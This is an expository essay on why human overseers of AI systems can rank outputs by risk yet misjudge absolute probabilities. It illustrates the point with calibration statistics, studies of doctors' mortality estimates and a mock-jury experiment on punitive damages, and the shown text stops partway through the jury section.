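# Why human overseers can rank AI outputs but misjudge absolute risk

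## Ranking and calibration: the terms and the measures

An overseer of an AI system is a person who judges the system's outputs, or the risk the system poses, in order to train it or to decide whether anyone may use it. Much of this work is comparison. For example, an overseer might read two chatbot answers about mixing medicines and correctly say that answer A is more likely to hurt somebody than answer B. This is a comparative judgment, a statement that one case has more of some quality than another. The same overseer may have no idea whether the chance of harm from answer A is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Giving a figure would be an absolute judgment, which assigns a single case a number or grade on a fixed scale. Either figure is consistent with the ranking, but a hospital considering whether to offer the chatbot to patients would want to know which is correct.

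Statisticians have long distinguished two skills in weather forecasting and medical risk prediction, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a judge's scores rank cases with the bad outcome above cases without it, regardless of the scores' absolute values. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. Neither guarantees the other. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is right on average but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Doctors estimating the chance of death often rank patients well but get the probabilities wrong. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools for predicting harm from surgery, that the standard measure of discrimination does not show whether the overall size of the risk is right.

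### A thousand outputs

Suppose an overseer scores 1,000 outputs for their chance of doing harm. The outputs fall into three groups, and the overseer does not know any group's true harm rate.

| True harm rate | Outputs | Harmful | Harmless | Overseer says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 693 | 10% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 | 30% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60% |

The order is right and every number is too high.

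The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the chance that a random case with the event has a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists how to calculate it by counting. Applied to AI outputs, their method pairs every harmful output with every harmless one. Each pair counts as 1 if the harmful output has the higher score, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUC is the average over all pairs.

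The example has 37 harmful and 963 harmless outputs, which makes 35,631 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output. Each of the 20 harmful outputs in the riskiest group ranks above the 883 harmless ones in the two lower groups, which gives 17,660 correctly ordered pairs. Each of the 10 in the middle group ranks above the 693 harmless ones in the lowest group, which adds 6,930. The other 8,351 pairs are ties and count as half each. The total is 28,765.5, which divided by 35,631 gives an AUC of 0.81.

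That calculation used the figures 10%, 30% and 60% only to settle which of two outputs ranked higher. The true rates of 1%, 5% and 20% would also give 0.81, and so would one, two and three in a million. The same holds for any strictly increasing function g, meaning that g(x) is greater than g(y) exactly when x is greater than y. Replacing every score x with g(x) leaves every win, tie and loss as it was, so the average doesn't change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a sample of 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

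Absolute judgments have both discrimination and calibration. In Hanley and McNeil's data, a single reader rated 109 brain scans, one at a time, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal, and the AUC was 0.893. They argue that computing the AUC is mathematically equivalent to reconstructing random pairs of scans and using the separate ratings to simulate which of the two the reader would have picked as abnormal. A set of numbers can therefore rank cases well even if the numbers are wrong as probabilities. A set of pure comparisons has no calibration to test, because it contains no probabilities.

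### How far off the numbers are

The crudest test of calibration, which statisticians call calibration in the large, compares the average stated risk with the actual rate of harm. The overseer's stated risks add up to 70 + 60 + 60 = 190 expected harms, or 19% of the outputs, but only 37 harms occurred, or 3.7%. The ratio of observed to expected harms is therefore 0.19, whereas a calibrated judge would have a ratio of 1. This kind of error can arise without anyone's judgment changing. Bedford and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model for the risk of death in heart surgery, came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred because patients and practice had changed since it was built.

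An average can come out right by luck, with high estimates too high and low ones too low. The calibration slope picks this up. It works on log odds: a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. One then fits a logistic regression,

log odds of harm = a + b × (log odds of the stated probability),

and b is the slope. A slope of 1 is the target. Below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme, and above 1 they are too timid, meaning that they bunch together more than the true risks do. In the example b is about 1.23. The overseer's 60% and 10% differ by a factor of 13.5 in odds, whereas the true 20% and 1% differ by a factor of nearly 25. An overseer can thus be much too alarmed about everything and yet too timid about the differences between one output and another. The slope alone would give no hint of the alarm, which shows up in the intercept instead.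 With b fixed at 1, the value of a that brings the total right is about −2.04, which means that the stated odds are nearly eight times too high.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart-disease model that Austrian doctors tried on 4,888 new patients. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so its risk estimates were both too high overall and too extreme. The paper also sets out a stricter standard than slope and average: of all the cases given a 10% risk, 10 in 100 should have the event. Of the 700 outputs that the overseer put at 10%, one in 100 did. The paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without to draw a precise curve of stated against observed risk. That would take about 5,400 outputs at the example's harm rate and 2 million at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The overseer in the opening paragraph is unlikely ever to get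 that much feedback.

The Brier score puts discrimination and calibration into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)².

A lower score is better. Of the 700 outputs the overseer put at 10%, the 7 harmful ones add 0.9² = 0.81 each and the 693 harmless ones add 0.1² = 0.01 each, for a total of 12.6. The other two groups add 22 and 32, bringing the sum to 66.6. Dividing by the 1,000 outputs gives a score of 0.067. If the overseer had stated the true rates, the score would have been 0.032.

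Someone who knew only the overall harm rate and assigned a 3.7% risk to every output would have a Brier score of 0.036. That person would have an AUC of 0.5 but a clearly better Brier score than the overseer. Brier (1950), the meteorologist who devised the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, intended forecasters without skill to do best by stating the long-run frequency and to score worse if they feigned certainty. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so the original scores are double the modern ones.) A small Brier score is therefore not proof of skill when events are rare, since nearly any cautious forecast will have one.

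Brier's paper describes a human forecaster much like the invented overseer. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast chance was under 20%, and it became more frequent with each step up the scale. When the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecasts were in the right order, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

### What an order can decide

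How much harm bad calibration does depends on how the numbers will be used. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that keeps the order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, which runs from 1 to 10, the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. The scores that the Bradley–Terry model fits to comparisons are like this, since the model uses only the differences between them. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense on it, and only the unit can be changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement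 in Science* lists probability among the absolute scales, which allow no change at all.

A reader can safely take only an order from the overseer's 10%, 30% and 60%, even though they look like points on an absolute scale. Much the same is true of the five-point and seven-point ratings that overseers often fill in. Stevens recognized that researchers would keep averaging such ratings and thought that outlawing the practice would serve no good purpose, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ratings are unequal.

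A ranking is enough for some decisions, such as choosing the less dangerous of two outputs or picking the riskiest 100 outputs for a team to review today. But this works only when risk is the only quality that matters. If the riskier output is also more useful, someone has to weigh the extra risk against the extra usefulness, which requires knowing how large each is. Deciding whether 100 reviews a day are enough also requires knowing how large the risks are.

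A threshold also needs a magnitude, because choosing one means weighing the harm of false alarms against the benefit of correct ones. Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors work this out for ADNEX, where doctors often operate extensively if the chance of cancer is 10% or more. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, at a threshold t, the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a correct alarm equals t / (1 − t). Blocking outputs above 25% therefore means accepting up to three harmless outputs blocked for each harmful one stopped.

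Applied to the thousand outputs, that rule blocks the 300 that the overseer marked at 30% or 60%. With the true rates it would block none, since even the riskiest group has a rate of 20%. Of the 300 blocked outputs, 30 are harmful and 270 are not. That is nine harmless outputs for each harmful one, three times the agreed limit. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves that a threshold rule does better than blocking nothing only if the event rate among the flagged cases exceeds the threshold. Here the rate is 10% and the threshold is 25%. Net benefit, the standard measure of usefulness, is the share of true alarms minus the share of false ones weighted by t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold. Here it is 0.03 − 0.27/3 = −0.06. Blocking nothing scores zero, so the overseer does worse than that despite ranking the outputs well.

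Real models err in the same way. Van Calster, McLernon and their co-authors cite a test of two British models of heart risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so anyone who chose by AUC would have chosen the wrong model. At the usual cut-off of 20% risk, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110.

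AI judges of AI systems show the same pattern. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector of alignment failures on 31 benchmarks. Its median AUC within a benchmark was 0.905, but its average stated probability missed the true failure rate by a median of 12.5 percentage points. The probabilities looked close to right when pooled across the benchmarks, because errors on some offset errors on others. How much such errors matter depends on where the cut-off lies. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) compares decisions to allow, flag or intervene for image generators before and after recalibration, which fits a function that turns scores into probabilities matching observed outcomes. About 17% of the decisions changed in the worst case shown. Changes peaked at cut-offs between roughly 0.45 and 0.60 and were fewer near the ends of the scale, where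 most samples fell clearly on one side of the cut-off.

### Accuracy and agreement

All these measures require a known outcome, and often there is no way to get one. No later event reveals the correct sum for a jury to award, and a catastrophe that has never occurred has no observed frequency. In such cases researchers instead measure whether judges agree with one another, but judges can agree and still be wrong. If a second overseer also marked the three groups 10%, 30% and 60%, the two would agree perfectly and both would be wrong by the same amount. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) notes that agreement among a panel of four AI judges shows they are consistent, but all four may still differ from a human.

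Even agreement is easy to overstate. Two overseers who each flag 5% of outputs at random, without reading them, will agree on about 90% of the outputs. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and complete agreement at 1. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found no such correction in 26 of 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents.

When researchers do make the correction, agreement can be low. In the medical study, two clinicians independently judged the same 50 AI responses. One found 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%, and their kappa was 0.47. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI answers on mental health. The reliability of a single rater was below 0.40, the threshold for poor reliability, on every quality they rated. It was lowest, at 0.087, for how the answers handled boundaries and ethical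 disclaimers. The experts also disagreed systematically, which the study attributes to their different clinical frameworks. Averaging such ratings produces a middle position between schools of thought, and there is no particular reason to expect that position to be correct.

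## Doctors estimating the chance of death and disease

A doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient will die within a year can be checked a year later. Medicine therefore has a large stock of expert judgments with known outcomes, which overseers of AI systems usually lack. For deaths soon after an operation or an admission to hospital, the evidence mostly supports the common view that clinicians can tell which of two patients is sicker but can't reliably estimate the risk for either. For complications and recovery, doctors often get the order wrong as well.

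### Deaths after amputation

One of the fullest tests is PERCEIVE, a study of people who lost a leg because of poor circulation or diabetes. *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation* (Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 537 patients at 38 centres, most of them in the UK. Before the operation, surgeons and anaesthetists who knew the patient estimated the chance of death within a year, usually by marking a line from 0 to 100%. They made 919 predictions for 482 patients. Of the 496 patients with complete records, 141 (28.4%) died within the year.

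The C-statistic was 0.715, which the study calls acceptable. This is well above guessing, but more than a quarter of the pairs of one patient who died and one who survived were still ranked in the wrong order.

The doctors predicted about 20% more deaths than occurred. Their estimates were also much too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.549. If a doctor gave one patient ten times the odds of death of another, the real odds typically differed by a factor of only about 3.5. The study's slope and intercept imply that about 56% of patients given an 80% risk died, as did about 15% of those given a 10% risk. Most of the excess predicted deaths therefore came from the patients the doctors thought most likely to die.

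The study ran three statistical tools on the same group of patients, leaving out those with missing data.

| | C-statistic | Slope | Predicted ÷ actual deaths | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons and anaesthetists | 0.715 | 0.549 | 1.20 | 0.200 |
| American amputation tool | 0.755 | 1.040 | 0.83 | 0.158 |
| New Zealand vascular surgery tool | 0.717 | 0.927 | 0.85 | 0.178 |
| New Zealand general surgery tool | 0.646 | 0.580 | 0.21 | 0.245 |

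The clearest comparison with the doctors is the New Zealand vascular surgery tool, which ranked patients no better than they did but gave probabilities far closer to the truth. The doctors' Brier score was 0.200, barely better than the score of about 0.203 that would come from giving every patient a 28.4% risk. Their ranking was informative, but their inaccurate probabilities cancelled nearly all of its value on this measure. Formulas can also be poorly calibrated. The general surgery tool, built on data from 270,105 patients, predicted only about a fifth as many deaths as occurred.

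Surgeons and anaesthetists in the study also estimated the chance of death within 30 days. They ranked patients better than they did over one year, with a C-statistic of 0.758, but their estimates of absolute risk were less accurate. They predicted 1.9 times as many deaths as occurred.

### Deaths on a Danish admission unit

Brabrand, Hallas and Knudsen (2014), in *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, asked nurses, nursing assistants and doctors at a hospital in Esbjerg to estimate, as a percentage, each new patient's chance of dying in hospital. Staff gave their estimates right after first assessing the patient, without waiting for test results. There were 2,848 admissions and 89 deaths, a rate of 3.1%. The doctors' AUC was 0.761 and the nursing staff's was 0.823. Both groups' estimates failed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients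 by stated risk and compares expected with actual deaths in each group.

The study's breakdown by risk band shows how they failed. It covers only patients with enough recorded vital signs for a separate risk score.

| Stated risk | Died, doctors' estimates | Died, nursing staff's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4% | 5 of 342 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,071 (1.1%) |
| 5–9% | 3 of 80 (3.8%) | 5 of 160 (3.1%) |
| 10–100% | 5 of 97 (5.2%) | 15 of 172 (8.7%) |

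Deaths rise from band to band for both groups, so the order is right. But in the two upper bands, fewer patients died than even the lowest figure in the band would imply. (The paper describes the staff as generally too optimistic, which is hard to square with these counts.)

The study found that doctors with five or more years' experience had acceptable calibration, but this was based on 178 admissions and five deaths. With so few deaths, a test can easily miss bad calibration. Doctors filled in forms for only about a quarter of all admissions, which leaves little data for judging experienced doctors. The assessed patients were similar to the rest in age and death rate, so there is no clear sign that doctors picked the easy cases.

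A Dutch study of hip fractures shows that poorly calibrated estimates can pass the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. *Mortality Prediction in Hip Fracture Patients* (Karres, Zwiers and colleagues, 2022) collected emergency doctors' estimates of the risk of death within 30 days for 244 admissions. The doctors ranked the patients well, with an AUC of 0.79, but they put the average risk at 18.0% when only 7.4% of patients died. Their calibration slope was 0.70. Their estimates still passed the test with a p-value of 0.765, well above the 0.05 threshold, despite predicting more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

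The same caution applies to the most striking result from Esbjerg. A nurse and a doctor both assessed 507 admissions, and their estimates were within five percentage points of each other in 385. In those cases the AUC was 0.898 and calibration was almost perfect (p = 0.91). Having two people judge a patient separately may well help. However, most patients on the unit were at low risk, and estimates of 1% and 4% for someone with a minor complaint count as agreement. The estimates also passed the calibration test in cases where the nurse and doctor disagreed. The evidence that agreement improves ranking is stronger, since agreed estimates did significantly better than doctors' estimates alone in a direct comparison.

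### Where doctors also rank badly

Two systematic reviews of surgeons' predictions show how widely these results apply. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025), the larger of the two, covers 34 studies and 33,657 patients. "Gestalt" means the surgeon's overall impression, formed without a scoring tool. In the eight studies that measured how well surgeons ranked patients by risk of death around the time of surgery, the C-statistic ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Surgeons overestimated that risk in five of the six studies for which the review could calculate calibration. The exception used written summaries of only 30 cases.

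Surgeons' C-statistics for predicting complications ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Their average estimate was about right in two studies, too low in two and too high in two, so their errors had no consistent direction. Yang and colleagues suggest that complications are harder to predict because the surgeon has to consider so many possible events at once.

In PERCEIVE, surgeons' predictions of whether a patient would need further surgery on the amputated limb within a year had a C-statistic of only 0.627, and the surgeons overestimated this risk by 56%. Their predictions of whether patients would walk again scored 0.662. A second operation depends partly on the habits of whichever surgeon sees the patient later and on whether the patient agrees to it, which partly explains why it was hard to predict. An earlier review, *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative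 outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019), reports a worse result from Sammour and colleagues, who asked surgeons to predict leaks where they had rejoined the bowel. The surgeons' AUC was 0.4, which is worse than guessing, while an online calculator reached 0.84. Their average estimate was also too low, at 5% against an actual rate of 9.6%. With only 83 patients and about eight leaks, the exact AUC means little, but nothing in the data suggests that the surgeons could rank patients by risk.

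The time frame also matters. In a study of 5,099 heart-surgery patients that Yang and colleagues include, Jain and colleagues asked surgeons to estimate the risk of death without specifying a period. The estimates were 1.64 times the actual death rate at 30 days, 0.76 times the rate at one year and 0.29 times the rate at five years, so whether the surgeons overestimated or underestimated the risk depends on which period they had in mind. The C-statistic of their estimates also fell, from 0.73 at 30 days to 0.61 at one year. But an unspecified period can't explain all the errors, because PERCEIVE specified the period each time and still found overestimates.

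Clinicians can also understate the risk of death. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* reports on 1,833 people with incurable cancer who had recently entered palliative care. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time. But they predicted it for only 37% of the patients who died within a week, and nurses predicted it for only 35%.

### Estimates of disease

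Diagnosis provides a second kind of evidence, because doctors have to judge how likely a disease is when deciding whether to order or trust a test. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), 553 American primary care practitioners read four short case descriptions and estimated the chance of disease in each before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. About half of the practitioners were doctors in training, and 61 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. A panel of physicians worked out the correct probabilities from published research.

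The table gives the median estimate first, followed by the evidence-based range.

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
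| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

All twelve medians are above the range. Practitioners ranked the conditions better than they estimated their probabilities. They correctly put pneumonia far above the rest before testing, and heart disease above breast cancer. Only the urinary infection is clearly out of place, and its correct rank depends on how infection is defined, because the man described has no pain or difficulty urinating, and doctors now classify bacteria without symptoms as a separate condition. Four cases are too few to measure how well practitioners distinguish higher from lower risks, however, so the survey is mainly evidence about the size of their estimates.

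Practitioners' treatment choices were often consistent with their high estimates. After a positive exercise test, 78% would treat the patient for heart disease, although the chance of disease was at most 11%. Morgan and colleagues conclude that overestimates probably contribute to needless treatment. One objection is that reading a paragraph and writing down a percentage is quite unlike treating a patient. One participant told the researchers that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine." If doctors decide by recognizing patterns and give a number only because they are asked for one, the number may be a poor guide to what they would do.

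*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) gives some support to this objection. General practitioners in Switzerland and the United States read written cases of possible appendicitis or bacterial sore throat. The researchers had built the cases from scoring systems so that each had a known range of risk. The doctors' estimates fell in the right range for only 29% of the appendicitis cases and 39% of the sore throat cases. Even so, their choices to treat, investigate or do neither mostly matched the recommendations, with a weighted kappa of 0.74 for appendicitis and 0.66 for sore throat. In the appendicitis cases, their decisions matched the true risk better than they matched the doctors' own estimates (kappa 0.61).

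These doctors evidently knew something useful about the patients that their percentages didn't reflect. But some of the risk ranges for appendicitis overlap, so the label "correct" is slightly arbitrary. The doctors also made their decisions on paper, as in Morgan's survey, so neither study shows what its doctors would do in a clinic.

Doctors also disagree widely about the numbers. Attia, Sibbritt and colleagues (2004), in *Generating pre-test probabilities*, posted three cases to doctors in Australia and England, and 819 replied. Their estimates for each case ranged from about 5% to 100%. One case was a woman with a swollen calf whose chance of a serious blood clot was 17%, according to a validated rule. Nine in ten of the Australian doctors put it at 47% or more, at least 30 percentage points too high. Individual doctors often guessed too high on one case and too low on another.

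This scatter also affects ranking. If one surgeon's 30% means the same as another's 60%, pooling their predictions will put some patients in the wrong order even if each surgeon ranks their own patients perfectly. PERCEIVE pooled surgeons' predictions, so its C-statistic may understate how well a single surgeon can compare two patients.

### Missing base rates

A base rate is how common an outcome is among similar cases. Base-rate neglect means judging a case by its own features without giving enough weight to that frequency, and *Why clinicians overtest* lists it among the reasons that doctors order needless tests. It can make a doctor's probability estimate badly wrong, but it does little to distort how the doctor compares two patients from the same group, since the base rate is the same for both.

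One question in Morgan's survey isolates the error. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Practitioners estimated the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, and their median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive and so do about 50 of the 999 healthy people, so about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the disease.

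The real diseases allow a rougher check. Morgan and colleagues used each practitioner's estimates before and after a test result to calculate how much the result had changed the odds. A positive mammogram multiplied them by a median of 44, compared with 13 to 33 in the published evidence. If practitioners had started from the correct 0.2–0.3% and overreacted just as much, they would have arrived at a cancer risk of about 8% to 12%, close to the correct 3–9% and far below 50%. Most of the error therefore came from the starting point. For the exercise test, practitioners multiplied the odds by 21, when the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 2.7. Even with the right starting point, they would have arrived at a risk between 17% and 49%, when the true figure is at most 11%, so unknown base rates explain this error much less well than the mammogram error.

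If doctors neglect base rates, they should exaggerate rare outcomes more than common ones. They did so in both studies that asked about the same patients over two periods. In PERCEIVE, predicted deaths were 1.9 times actual deaths at 30 days and 1.2 times at one year. In the hip fracture study, the ratio was 2.4 at 30 days and 1.7 at one year. *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (Schulman, Escarce and colleagues, 1992) found a similar pattern across 250 patients having exercise tests. Physicians' estimates were too high for patients from groups where heart disease was rare and too low for those from groups where it was common. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* also found mostly overestimates, and the underestimates were mostly for patients with a high chance of flu.

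Base-rate neglect would produce both this error and the apparently opposite one in PERCEIVE and the hip fracture study, where slopes below 1 mean that doctors exaggerated the differences between patients. A doctor who gives too little weight to how common an outcome is, and too much to what makes a patient look unwell, will give estimates that differ too little between rare and common outcomes and too much between patients.

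Doctors may misjudge risk partly because they struggle with the arithmetic. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites an experiment that presented a test's accuracy to doctors in different ways. 8% of their estimates were successful when they received the standard technical measures, compared with 73% when they received a graph.

### The cost of missing a case

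Another explanation is that doctors aren't really reporting probabilities. Missing a pneumonia can kill someone, whereas a needless course of antibiotics usually does much less harm. A doctor asked for the chance of pneumonia might therefore give a figure that already allows for this difference. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, propose that Morgan's survey picked up a "probability to act" of this kind. On their model, if a missed case is r times as costly as a false alarm, then

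stated odds = r × true odds.

This would lead even doctors who knew the true risks perfectly to rank them well but give inaccurate magnitudes. To match the survey, r would have to be 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease. Nixon and colleagues argue that doctors could plausibly hold such values, and they derive a similar ratio of 14.7 for pneumonia from older research on doctors' attitudes. They present the idea as a hypothesis and have not tested it on doctors.

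Several results suggest that the harm of leaving a disease untreated does not fully explain these overestimates. That harm should not depend much on whether a test came back positive or negative. Yet Morgan's median estimates, compared with the middle of each evidence range, put the odds of heart disease about 34 times too high after a positive exercise test and only 3.5 times too high after a negative one. They put the odds of breast cancer about 16 times too high after a positive mammogram and more than 100 times too high after a negative one. The question about an unnamed disease described no patient to protect and no treatment to give, and the median answer was still 95%.

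Multiplying the odds by a constant would also leave the calibration slope at 1, but doctors' slopes for death were 0.549 in PERCEIVE and 0.70 in the hip fracture study. In De Alencastro and colleagues, 61% of the estimates for appendicitis were too low, although the danger of missing a case should make doctors overstate the risk.

Caution may still partly explain these high estimates, especially in surgery. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons may overestimate risk because the stakes of an operation are high, and two studies in their review found more overestimation for planned operations than for urgent ones. Surgeons can postpone or refuse a planned operation, so exaggerating its risk has a practical use. But planned operations are also usually safer, so neglecting base rates would produce the same pattern. Surgeons may also remember deaths more vividly than uneventful recoveries.

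### Feedback, and the comparison with weather forecasters

American weather forecasters have published daily rain probabilities since the 1960s and have a reputation for good calibration. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow will know the answer by tomorrow night and will face the same question again the next day. Records also give the base rate, which is how often it rains in that place at that time of year. A surgeon who estimates the chance of death within a year must wait a year for the answer and may never hear it. Gwilym and colleagues note that surgeons may stop seeing amputation patients once the wound has healed, before anyone fits an artificial leg. In their study, physiotherapists and specialist nurses ranked patients' chances of walking slightly better than consultant surgeons did, with C-statistics of 0.692 and 0.674 respectively.

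Knowing the outcome does not seem to be enough to make surgeons well calibrated. They are likely to hear about deaths within 30 days, yet in PERCEIVE they overestimated the risk of these far more than the risk of death within a year, although they ranked patients better at 30 days. Years of practice don't reliably help either. Consultant surgeons in that study had a slope of 0.543 for deaths within a year, and trainees had 0.570. Attia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and years since graduation, and cardiologists did no better than other specialists on questions about the heart and circulation. Attia and colleagues attributed most of the scatter to a shortage of published base rates and simple decision rules. Seeing outcomes probably improves calibration only if somebody tallies them against the earlier estimates. The forecaster in Brier's 1950 paper was badly calibrated despite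 being able to see the weather every day.

Experiments with deliberate feedback have had mixed results:

- Woodfield and colleagues, whose study appears in both surgical reviews, had surgeons predict complications, told them the outcomes and then had them predict again for new patients. The surgeons' C-statistic rose from 0.78 to 0.90. A standard scoring tool improved only slightly on the new patients, so they can't have been much easier to rank. The reviews give no calibration figures for this experiment.
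- *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* describes a randomized trial with 125 Dutch interns who diagnosed chest X-rays. Confidence explained 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns without feedback, 12% among those who learned whether they were right, and 19% among those who also learned why. The interns' diagnoses improved too, so the feedback may not have made them better judges of their own confidence.
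- *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* found no such benefit on harder cases. Residents who saw the correct answers even became underconfident about cases they had diagnosed correctly.

The last two experiments measured doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses, which is related to judging a patient's risk but not the same task. None of the three experiments gave doctors the practice that weather forecasters get from spending years stating probabilities on a clearly defined question and quickly learning the answer each time.

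Forecasters also have the advantage that their forecasts don't change the weather. A patient whom doctors think likely to die may receive extra care and survive, which makes a sound estimate look too high. Brabrand and colleagues warn that such a patient may instead receive worse care and die as predicted. Even if every hospital kept perfect records, outcomes would therefore be a less reliable guide for doctors than the weather is for forecasters.

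## Mock juries that agreed on blame but not on dollars

Juries can't check the damages they award against a later outcome, as doctors can check their percentages against later deaths. American juries can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish wrongdoing and discourage more of it. Jurors have no standard amounts to go by, and lawyers aren't allowed to tell them what other juries awarded. When BMW sold an Alabama man a repainted car as new, the jury awarded him $4,000 for the loss and $4 million in punitive damages. A state appeal cut the punitive damages to $2 million, and in 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that even this was grossly excessive.

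*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reports an experiment on why punitive awards are so hard to predict. Participants largely agreed on which companies had behaved worst but disagreed greatly about how many dollars each should pay.

### Outrage, punishment and dollars

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each participant read short accounts of 10 lawsuits in which a customer sued a firm over an injury. The researchers varied the size of the firm in every case and the severity of the injury in four, which made 28 versions in all. They told participants to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group then rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, and another rated how severely it should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in punitive damages.

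Different social groups gave almost interchangeable average punishment ratings. Across the 28 cases, the correlation between men's and women's averages was .974, and between Black and white participants' averages it was .975, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Women's ratings were slightly harsher, by 0.37 of a point on average. Correlation ignores a constant difference like this, so it measures whether groups agree on which cases are worse, and by how much, but not whether they agree on the ratings themselves. Sunstein and his co-authors acknowledge that their participants agreed more about the ranking than about the absolute ratings.

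Averages over large groups also hide disagreement between individuals, and a jury traditionally has only 12 members. The researchers therefore simulated juries by computer. For each of the 28 cases, they formed a new jury by drawing 12 responses at random from one of the three groups, and took the median as the verdict. They built 60 sets of 28 verdicts for each kind of response and correlated every set with every other. The correlations estimate how consistent verdicts would be if courts tried the same cases again with new jurors.

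| What the jurors gave | Agreement between sets, 12 jurors | Agreement between sets, 30 jurors | Correlation with the community's award, 12 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0–6 | .87 | .95 | .71 |
| Punishment, 0–6 | .89 | .97 | .77 |
| Dollars | .42 | .80 | .69 |

The community's award for a case is the median of all the sums that participants named. Dollar juries of 30 agreed with each other less than punishment juries of 12 did. A set of 12-person dollar juries agreed more with a set of punishment juries (.51) than with another set of dollar juries (.42).

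In the case that drew the harshest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, and the 95% range for simulated juries ran from $500,000 to $15 million. A firm facing that lawsuit could expect severe punishment with some confidence, but it could not have predicted how much money to set aside.

### A scale without a unit

Sunstein and his co-authors draw their explanation from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. Stevens, whose classification of scales appeared earlier, developed magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers to lights or sounds in proportion to how bright or loud they seem. The experimenter often sets a reference point, or modulus, by announcing that a certain sound counts as 5. Without a modulus, people pick their own, so one listener may call a sound 200 and another may call it 10. If the first listener then gives a louder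 sound 500, the second will probably give it about 25. They agree that the new sound is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers are far apart.

A jury setting punitive damages is in the position of these listeners, since its scale starts at zero, has no upper end and comes with no modulus. The researchers call this "scaling without a modulus." Stevens's power law gives it a simple form:

award = k × severityⁿ.

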